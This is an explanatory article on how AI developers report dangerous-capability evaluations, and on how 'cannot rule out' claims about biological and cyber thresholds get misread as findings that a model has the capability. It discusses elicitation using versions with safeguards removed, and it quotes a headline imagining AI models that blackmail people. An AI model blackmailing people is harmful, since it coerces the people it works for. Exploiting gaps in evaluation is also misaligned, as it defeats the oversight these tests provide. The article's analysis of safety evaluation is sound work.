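# Confusing "cannot rule out" with "has the capability" in reports of AI risk

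## What a rule-out evaluation is and how it can end

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are meant only to show that the model lacks the ability. Sometimes they can't show this, because the model does too well or the testers have reasons to distrust a low score, and the developer reports that it cannot rule the ability out. It does not follow that the model has the ability or that an attack is now likely, though the statement is easy to misread that way.

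### Thresholds and uplift

Developers use these tests to carry out a promise about future models, that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will put stricter safeguards around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since built on these policies.

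The trigger for a promise like that is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Tight safeguards cost money and sometimes block a biologist's legitimate question, so a developer would rather not apply them to every model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic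 labels these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair, High and Critical. OpenAI ties both to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

These definitions depend on the idea of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic uses those of 2023, so a model can count as giving uplift even if last year's models would have helped just as much.

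Uplift also depends heavily on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did physical laboratory work, researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed the whole sequence of steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

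### Why developers look for absence first

Testers cannot responsibly give novices a model and let them try to build a weapon, although that would be the direct way to learn whether the model could help. Safer substitutes exist, such as trials in which volunteers do harmless laboratory work, but they are slow. Anthropic supported one such trial and found that more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends.

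Showing that a model *cannot* help often takes much less work than showing that it can. Suppose that nobody can do the dangerous task without some easier skill. A model that fails a fair test of that skill will then fail at the dangerous task too, so the tester gets an answer without handling a pathogen. A rule-out evaluation is a test that a developer uses in this way to show that a model is clearly below a capability threshold.

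Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives an example from outside biology. One of its thresholds was the point at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic said it would first check whether a model could complete, by itself, a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that can't do those tasks can't replace the researcher, so Anthropic would accept failure as enough to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

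Only failure at the software tasks supports a conclusion about whether a model can do the researcher's job. A model that completes these easier tasks may still be unable to do the job. Under Anthropic's policy, success at them required the company only to begin testing for the real threshold.

A model's failure at the easier stand-in task proves little if the model could reach the dangerous result without the easier skill. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the necessity of that skill among the assumptions that developers should state and defend. They think testers may be able to defend it where the worry is human misuse, provided the testers understand the threat as well as an attacker would. They see no clear way to defend it for AI systems acting on their own, since such systems might reach a goal by routes that no human would take.

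### One evaluation, step by step

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release, describes a full evaluation for chemical and biological weapons.

A rule-out evaluation starts from a threat scenario that describes who might attempt harm and where they would get stuck. For CB-1 the actor is an individual or group with basic training, and for CB-2 it is something like a funded team with expert backing. In both cases Anthropic worries mainly about long projects with many steps that tend to fail, so it learns little from a single correct answer to an alarming question. At the time, the CB-2 threshold referred to "significantly" helping such a team. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this wording covers many existing models, because they make scientists in general more productive. It tested for much stronger help, comparable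 to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and rewrote the threshold the following month.

Anthropic then used stand-in tasks: automated question sets and computer-based tasks, trials in which biologists wrote plans with the model's help, and an exercise in which more than a dozen specialists probed the model and graded its uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 meant it gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it gave rare insights that few experts could provide.

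A model can score low on such a task because it lacks the skill or because testers failed to bring the skill out. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out a model's full ability. The largest obstacle is usually the model's training to refuse, so Anthropic ran these tests partly on a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. Anthropic also gave the model search and research tools, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest automated score from any version tested. These steps were meant to match what a determined attacker might achieve after stealing the model or using prompts to get past its refusals.

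Elicitation is also where a rule-out most easily goes wrong. Anthropic (2026) admitted in an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. OpenAI says in its framework that if a model performs worse in tests than in real use, the company will either find a way around the behavior or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

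Testers should decide what score would count as a signal before they see the grades. In the specialists' exercise, Anthropic counted a median uplift grade of 2 or more as a meaningful signal of ability at the CB-1 level. For CB-2, it looked for a grade of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

The last step is a judgement that the scores don't settle. The median score was exactly at the CB-1 mark, but Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed that threshold. It was firmer about CB-2. No expert had given the top grade, and no participant in a separate trial had produced a plan free of critical shortcomings, so Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of that threshold.

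### Three endings

An evaluation of this kind can rule the capability out, as Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview against CB-2 did. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had covered the threats that matter, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills, and show that well-resourced researchers could not elicit useful results. It also had to forecast, at least informally, how much the scores would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. A gap in any of these leaves the conclusion unsupported, even if the scores are low.

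It can also end in a failed rule-out: the tests do not show that the model is below the threshold, and they do not show that it is above it either. One way to get there is a model that succeeds at the stand-in tasks, so that the cheap argument for absence is gone. Another is a low score that the testers can't trust, because time was short or the elicitation weak. Anthropic has described the resulting position in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, and those same passes don't amount to a strong argument that the risk is high. (Such tests have become saturated: nearly every new model does well on them.)

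The amount of evidence behind a failed rule-out varies. With Mythos Preview and CB-1, the developer had experts' grades that pointed to greater capability and an uplift trial with improved results. In other cases, the developer may have very little evidence. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.2 that there might be a substantial period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. A reader who is told only that a developer could not rule out a capability can't tell which of these situations applies.

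The last possible outcome is a demonstrated capability, meaning direct evidence that the model, or a person using it, can do what the threshold describes. Demonstrating a capability takes a different kind of study from ruling one out, and is subject to different errors. Poor elicitation can produce a false finding of absence, but it can't make an incapable model succeed. A developer may also assert that a capability is present based on its overall judgement, as Anthropic did for CB-1 in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Unlike a failed rule-out, this is a claim that the model has the capability, and readers can ask what evidence supports it.

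### The "sufficiently far below" rule

A developer with an inconclusive result still has to decide how to release the model. Anthropic's policy settled this in advance. From October 2024, it required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If the company could not, version 2.2 required it to "act as though" the model had crossed the threshold. For weapons, that meant moving to ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers it computes with), and checking that the model did not need the next level of safeguards.

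The words "sufficiently far" matter as much as the burden of proof. Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach the threshold even if a moderately resourced group made plausible improvements to its prompting, tools and fine-tuning, because someone might steal or modify the model in the months after testing. A model could therefore be below the threshold on the day of the test and still fail this standard.

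So the same safeguards applied to three different models: one that had crossed the threshold, one that was below it by too small a margin, and one whose position nobody could establish. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It said that it had not yet determined whether the model required those protections, and that it might remove them if further testing showed that the model had not passed the threshold.

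Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 does not include the "act as though" rule. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it must discuss whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds, so its system cards put less emphasis on the terms "rule-out" and "rule-in". The ambiguity remains, however, and Anthropic now has less reason to resolve it. The company says it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when adequate safeguards are already in place, because less depends on the answer.

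### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Most reports about a model in this position contain some mixture of the following:

- The tests did not exclude the capability.
- The model has the capability.
- The developer added safeguards.
- Harm is likely.

They concern different things: the state of the evidence, the model, the company's conduct, and the world outside. The Mythos Preview card shows how much they can differ. Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 and would not say with confidence that the model had it. It applied strong safeguards anyway, and it judged the remaining catastrophic risk in that category to be "very low but not negligible". A company can also apply safeguards when it judges that a model falls short of a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not cross CB-2, though this was much less clear than with earlier models. It still introduced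 protections in response to that threshold as well, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out.

The confusion is treating "the tests did not exclude the capability" as if it meant "the model has the capability", or even "harm is likely". Concluding that the model has the capability requires evidence that the tests would have come out differently if the capability were absent, and passing an easy stand-in task may not provide it. Even if the model has the capability, harm requires someone who wants to use it, has the materials and laboratory skill that no model provides, and gets past the safeguards. Under the rule Anthropic followed in 2025, failing to establish that a model was safely below the threshold was reason enough to add safeguards. News of added safeguards makes both mistakes easier to make, because readers naturally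 assume that a company adds them only after finding a danger.

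## How system cards word the result

A developer usually gives its verdict on a threshold more than once in a system card, in the summary at the front, in the chapter on the threat, and often again after the test results. The wording can differ between those places and can change again in the next model's card. These differences matter because some phrases describe the model, while others describe only what the company has decided to do about it.

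Most of the verdicts below are precautionary classifications, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold without having established that it did. To report one accurately, a company has to state both the decision and the doubt. People who shorten the text tend to cut the doubt, because it takes a sentence or a paragraph to explain, while the decision fits into a few words, such as "treated as High".

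### Claude Opus 4: a "need" for safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), a technical report released with Claude Opus 4, says that the company had not determined whether the model required ASL-3 and "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

Anthropic could not rule out a need for safeguards here. That need does not establish that the model has a dangerous ability, because under the "sufficiently far below" rule a model could need ASL-3 without having crossed the threshold.

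Read literally, that rule made ASL-3 mandatory, because Anthropic could not say that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Yet Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it did not know whether the model's capabilities "actually require" the protections, and it described the launch as a case in which its policy "allows" extra caution. These passages are consistent only if "require" has two meanings, one about the company's rules and one about what the model can do, with Anthropic's doubt being about the latter.

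Its reason was that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks. This shows that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than Sonnet 3.7, but not how close. The decision to apply ASL-3 is also weak evidence of how close it was, because Anthropic had decided after the Sonnet 3.7 launch to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary.

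Anthropic wrote more plainly when it had reached a conclusion. It "determined" that Claude Opus 4 did not require ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, and wrote that Claude Sonnet 4, a related model, did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern.

### ChatGPT agent: no "definitive evidence"

Two months later OpenAI was in a similar position with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and added that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

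The first statement is only about OpenAI's conduct, since "treat" describes how the company will handle the launch, not what the model can do. The second is about evidence, and a developer can lack definitive evidence because it has no evidence at all or because it has three strong studies and a few remaining doubts.

OpenAI narrowed this down later in the card. It wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that the new one was an incremental improvement. It believed that steps like these, taken together, "can move the model across" the threshold. It did not write that this step had done so. So there was some evidence for the capability, and OpenAI's argument rested on the direction of travel more than on any single result. (The outside experts it consulted were divided in a similar way: they saw substantial help for people with laboratory experience, and thought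 that inexperienced users would still need practical skills.)

The same card shows how OpenAI words an actual finding. OpenAI reported that the model's cybersecurity results were "below our High capability threshold", and did not say it was treating the launch as High capability in that area.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) has the fullest version of the caveat. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence, but this time it added that it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model "may be capable enough" for a High rating.

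That clause contains three hedges ("cannot rule out", "the possibility", "may"). Logically, one would be enough, but the other two make the claim hard to mistake for a finding. In the cybersecurity chapter, OpenAI was blunter: "we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities."

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws that an attacker can use, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold for each test. Earlier models had all missed at least one threshold, which let OpenAI place them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach all three, so OpenAI could no longer place it below High on the same grounds.

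OpenAI said that doing well on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. But it used the word "threshold" for both the passing marks on the tests and the capability level itself. It called GPT-5.3-Codex "the first model to pass all thresholds across all three evaluations", which out of context sounds like the model has crossed the High threshold. It means only that the model passed all three tests, so the tests did not rule out High capability.

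### Claude Mythos 5: several strengths of claim in one card

By June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it had replaced its older weapons threshold with CB-1 and CB-2. The main statement on CB-1 is in section 2.1.2.2 of the model's *System Card* (2026), where Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. It then described its assessments as "consistent with" a model that gives specific, usable information that would save even specialists substantial time. It concluded, "We therefore treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities."

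Each of those phrases commits the company to less than it may seem to. Full confidence is a very demanding standard, and a developer could truthfully write that sentence whether it thought the odds were 55 percent or 95 percent. "Consistent with" means that the results fit the description, but they might also fit a model that falls somewhat short of CB-1. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic training, which is different from saving a specialist time. The word "therefore" then connects this evidence to a decision about how to treat the model.

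Anthropic used stronger wording elsewhere in the card. After the automated tests, it wrote that the results support the view that the model's "CB-1 capabilities remain strong", which presupposes that the model has them, although Anthropic had declined to say so a few pages earlier. In its conclusions, it wrote that the evidence would make it classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", which places the burden of proof on showing that the model is not CB-1. Anthropic based this partly on Mythos 5 doing well compared with previous models for which it "did not rule out" CB-1.

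A journalist could quote any of these accurately. "Difficult to say" and "remain strong" would give readers quite different ideas of what Anthropic believed.

### From "treat as having" to "has"

Anthropic kept the June wording for its next large release, Claude Opus 5. In the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), published in July, it wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities". In the main statement in June, the company had cited what its assessments suggested about Mythos 5 itself. In the main statement for Opus 5, it instead wrote that the model was broadly more capable than earlier models it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

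This argument supports safeguards for Opus 5, because if Anthropic could not rule out the capability in Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, it has no grounds for ruling it out in Opus 5. But the argument does not show that Opus 5 has the capability, since Anthropic had not claimed that Sonnet 4.6 had it.

In September the summary changed to a claim about the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and that the company held its judgement on the two weapons thresholds "with some uncertainty".

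The chapter behind that summary had barely changed. Anthropic again found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and again relied on a comparison with models it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1. After the automated tests it wrote that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold, and in its conclusions it gave the model "the same CB-1 designation" as Mythos 5. If anything, the main statement had less support than the one in June, because Anthropic had dropped the sentences about what its own assessments suggested.

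The scores had not moved much either. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, while Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. Biology experts who had tried both models rated the new one as equivalent or lower. Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 on the long tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 passed that threshold on the first task, where Mythos 5 had fallen just short. But Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 0.81 on that task in April, and Anthropic had not been willing to say that Mythos Preview had CB-1.

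So the move from "treat as having" to "has" looks like a change in wording. Anthropic's staff may have become more confident over the summer for reasons they did not set out. The two phrasings can also describe the same state of mind, since a person can think something is probably true without being fully confident in it. Even so, readers of the September summary learned that a model could help with weapons, whereas the July summary described how Anthropic was handling a model.

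In the September summary, Anthropic also described the CB-1 threshold more loosely, as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone with basic technical training to synthesize a known weapon. The full definition requires *significant* help that extends to deploying the weapon as well as making or obtaining it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It is therefore easier to be sure that a model meets the summary's version.

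Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic classified a test result as "inconclusive", a plainer word than it used in its verdicts on CB-1. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones.

### "Does not cross"

The verdicts on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, are denials, and they can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 "does not cross" CB-2, but in the same sentence called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Later in the card it placed the model "near the border" of the threshold. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success.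 It also thought the model might now stand in for a world-class expert in a few areas.

None of this contradicts "does not cross", which is a best judgement about which side of the threshold the model is on. It is a weaker statement than Anthropic required in 2025, when a model had to be *sufficiently far* below a threshold. A reader who remembers the old rule may therefore wrongly assume that "does not cross" includes a safety margin.

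Later cards use firmer wording. In July, Anthropic wrote that it had "determined" that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2, because it had evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. The inference is reasonable, but it cannot be more certain than the June verdict on Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not repeat there the admission that the June verdict was unusually unclear.

Anthropic used "determined" again for Mythos 5.1 in September, this time with somewhat more evidence. In June, two of three teams of general biologists working with Mythos 5 had outperformed all three teams that included specialists, which Anthropic regarded as its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's advanced biology skills, as it had with Mythos 5.

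### How a label loses its caveat

A precautionary label can lose its caveat over time, as OpenAI's cards show. When the company first treated a model as High in biology, in July 2025, it admitted both times it announced the decision that it lacked definitive evidence. In the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, in February 2026, OpenAI wrote only that the model "is being treated as High capability on biology", like other recent models. It heavily hedged the new cybersecurity label in the same introduction, so a reader who compared the two might well conclude that OpenAI was unsure about cybersecurity and sure about biology.

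In a later chapter of that card, OpenAI changed the label. It wrote twice that it was treating the model as "High risk" in biology and chemistry, and it referred to other models that "reach this designation". In OpenAI's framework, High is a level of capability. Risk also depends on who has access to the model and how well the safeguards work, so "High risk" is a different claim, for which OpenAI gave no separate argument.

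The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) opens with nearly the same text as the one from July 2025. It keeps the sentence about treating the launch as High and activating the safeguards, and the sentence about giving priority to biological tests over chemical ones. It leaves out the four sentences that stood between them, in which OpenAI admitted that it lacked definitive evidence and explained why it was acting anyway.

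OpenAI did not report in the biology chapter of either card that it had become more confident, and in March it still wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High. It may have been more confident by then, which would have made the old caveat out of date. Readers have to go back to the ChatGPT agent card to learn what the label originally meant.

The doubt was dropped from the cybersecurity label too, and sooner. In the introduction to the March card, OpenAI mentioned the safeguards for High capability but not the doubt. The chapter on cybersecurity contains the full caveat, but it opens with a different reason for the rating. GPT-5.4 Thinking performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI treated it as High too "because of this strong performance." A reader who stopped there would think the rating was based on a high score.

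OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models. In the paragraph that sets out their ratings, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, without adding a caveat, and that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. Although the two statements look alike, the first describes OpenAI's conduct and the second is a finding about the models.

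Statements that a model lacks a capability also vary in strength. In February, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "does not reach" High in self-improvement. In March it made a much stronger claim, writing that GPT-5.4 Thinking did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching that level and that it could "rule this out". By July it had returned to "reach" for the GPT-5.6 models. Readers can't tell from the wording alone whether these models came closer to High or OpenAI simply preferred the shorter phrase.

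A month later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did not use the word "treat" and wrote that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". The words in brackets suggest that OpenAI mainly wanted to say that these models were not Critical. But the sentence still presents High as the result of an assessment, whereas in February the company had written that it could not be certain. OpenAI used "treat" again in a September post, which referred to the first model that it had "treated as High capability in cybersecurity".

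### Astra: a change of wording with a stated reason

The August post was about Astra, a model that OpenAI was then preparing to release. Based on a few days of testing, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It called the evaluations preliminary and qualified the statement with "at this time".

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated a changed claim, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI explained that it had run more evaluations, including expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence may not be enough to meet the definition of Critical, but readers can see when OpenAI changed its mind and the reason it gave. Anthropic published its summary on Mythos 5.1 the same day and gave no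 comparable explanation of why "treat as having" had become "has".

### The phrases in order

The table below lists claims that a model has the capability, from weakest to strongest. It leaves out findings that a model lacks the capability. The order follows the plain meaning of the words, and some neighbouring rows could be swapped.

| Wording | Developer, model and date | What the developer claims |
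|---|---|---|
| "treating" the models as High capability, with no reason beside it | OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | How it will handle the models |
| "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It has not shown that the ordinary safeguards are enough |
| "cannot rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough" | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The tests did not exclude the capability |
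| no "definitive evidence", with earlier models "on the cusp" | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | There is some evidence of the capability, short of proof |
| "may cross the CB-1 threshold" | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (after the automated tests) | The results support the possibility |
| "difficult to say with full confidence", so "treat" as having it | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (main statement) | The evidence fits the capability but does not settle the question |
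| CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary" | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (conclusions) | It presumes the capability until someone shows otherwise |
| "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold" | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models, August 2026 | It evaluated the models and placed them at this level |
| "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (summary) | The model has the capability, with some uncertainty |
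| "We now believe Astra meets the Critical" threshold | OpenAI, Astra, September 2026 | The model has the capability, on evidence that the company describes |

Claude Mythos 5.1 is in the table twice, four rows apart, because the result is worded differently in two passages of the same document. The stronger wording is in the summary.

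## How news reports and policymakers restate the result

Most people learn about a system card from a news story, whose writer has to fit the result into a headline and a few opening sentences. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and each outlet that covered the launch handled this caveat differently.

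### Fortune's headline and its sixth paragraph

On July 18, 2025, the day after the tool's launch, Fortune published *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), which made several claims of different strengths. The headline, which ends "dangerous bioweapon development", states the ability as fact. The summary beneath it says researchers found that the model "could also potentially help" novices. The article then opens with a joke that the product promises to help with spreadsheets, travel and, "just maybe", a biological weapon.

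Nolan left out the hedges in the second paragraph. After reporting that OpenAI had classified the tool as High, Nolan wrote, "This means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices and enable them to create known threats. Nolan was applying the definition of High to the model, which would be fair if OpenAI had found that the model met it. But OpenAI had only decided to handle the model as if it did.

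In the same paragraph, Nolan also wrote that terror attacks with biological or chemical weapons could become more likely and frequent, citing OpenAI's framework. The framework associates that danger with High capability, so it applies to ChatGPT agent only if the model has that capability.

Nolan reported the caveat accurately, but later in the article. In the fourth paragraph, Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, says that the company "can't say for sure" that the model can enable a novice to create severe harm. In the sixth, Nolan cites Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, in reporting that the company did not have definitive evidence. Someone who reads only the headline sees the claim that the model can help novices but misses that its developer doesn't know whether it can.

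Fortune's headline also blurs the difference between the product and the model that testers used. OpenAI ran many of its biology tests on a helpful-only version, while customers got a version with refusals and monitoring. Barak distinguished the two by referring to what "an unmitigated ChatGPT Agent" might do. Even clear evidence that the helpful-only version could help a novice would not show that the product could.

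### Semafor and IBTimes UK

Semafor's much shorter *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) appeared four days later. Its first sentence is more careful than its headline, saying only that the model "might raise" the risk.

Semafor correctly reported that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High, but gave as the reason that the model could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quoted words come from a sentence in which OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could do this. Semafor replaced that disclaimer with "could potentially", which is still a hedge and doesn't reverse the meaning, but readers can no longer tell that OpenAI had tested for the ability and fallen short of proof. OpenAI also gave a different reason, which was that the model had improved a little on earlier models that were already close to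 High.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* uses the strongest verbs. The outlet wrote that testing "revealed" that the agent could help non-experts carry out harmful actions, and that internal testing and external audits "confirmed" that it could give step-by-step help with biological threats.

The tests give some support for the claim about step-by-step help. Two virologists from SecureBio, an outside group that tested the model for OpenAI, spent about ten hours with it. They found that it could handle several parts of a complex request in one conversation, which they thought made the path to harm clearer. The claim about non-experts has much less support, because none of the biology tests in the card had a novice carry out a task with the model's help. Seven experts rated how much the model might help people with different levels of experience. They thought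 its mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in common laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

IBTimes UK also changed the caveat. It reported that there was no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe biological harm, whereas OpenAI's doubt was about whether the model *could* help someone cause such harm. A lack of evidence of past harm means little for a product that had only just launched, and the changed caveat leaves the claim that the model could assist non-experts unqualified.

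### TIME on Claude Opus 4, and a later case

TIME had covered a similar decision by Anthropic in May 2025, in an interview with Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist. Perrigo's article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, kept closer to the source than Fortune's did. The headline is about the safeguards, and Perrigo writes in the first sentence that the newest models "might be capable" of helping terrorists.

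The alarming part of the article comes from Kaplan, who said that a person could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". A few paragraphs later Kaplan said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", only that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it out. Both quotations are hedged, but people are far more likely to repeat the first because it raises the prospect of a pandemic.

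Perrigo introduced the caveat by writing that Anthropic was "not entirely certain" that the new model posed severe bioweapon risks. This wording is a little too strong, because a person who is not entirely certain of something usually believes it, and Kaplan had declined to claim that the model posed these risks.

Kaplan also told Perrigo that in trials with novices, Claude Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search or earlier models. The trials that Anthropic has described measure only the quality of a written plan. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

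Other outlets then retold the interview. Xataka On ran the headline *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons*. In TIME, a person makes the weapon with the model's help. The headline omits that person, along with the materials and laboratory work they would need.

A more recent example comes from the use of models rather than from tests. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people might have been using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios article, reported the disclosure and quoted Anthropic's reading that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of research efforts that were tied to states of concern and routinely got around its access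 controls. The headline is stronger than that quotation, though the article draws on other research too. Readers could easily misinterpret the cases, because an attempt to use a model shows that somebody thought it might help but is much weaker evidence that it did.

### What the companies' own people said

The stronger reading was already in the post by Barak that Fortune quoted: "Based our evaluations and those of our experts, the risk is very real." Barak said that models may have provided only what a search engine would in 2024, but that this was "definitely not true today".

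Barak said both that the risk was very real and that OpenAI couldn't say for sure, and the two statements are consistent. A one-in-three chance that a model can help a novice cause mass casualties would be a real risk, even though nobody would know whether the model has that ability. But "the risk is very real" is easy to repeat and sounds as if OpenAI had found that the model has it.

OpenAI's staff also helped make the label sound like a finding. In the system card, the company had decided to "treat" the launch as High, but Barak and Gu both wrote in their posts about the launch that OpenAI had "classified" the model as High. Fortune and IBTimes UK used the same verb. Gu explained that OpenAI could give a model this label even if the risk was not certain, but neither article included this explanation.

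The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken in broader terms. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), he warned that an adversary could use superintelligence to design a bioweapon, and said that the models' biological capability had become quite significant. A journalist who has heard this from him may reasonably take "has the ability to aid" to be the company's view.

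### Reports written for governments

Expert reports for policymakers have mostly kept the caveat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after they "could not rule out the possibility" that new systems could help novices develop weapons. It adds that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how much AI increases the overall risk, and that some experts see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. An October update to the 2025 edition similarly says that developers took precautions "despite incomplete evidence about real-world risks".

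Several summaries of the 2026 report also kept the caveat. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, repeated "could not rule out the possibility" word for word. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, kept the uncertainty about real-world risk and the practical barriers. *International AI safety report 2026*, a short summary on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, gave cyberattacks as its example of malicious use.

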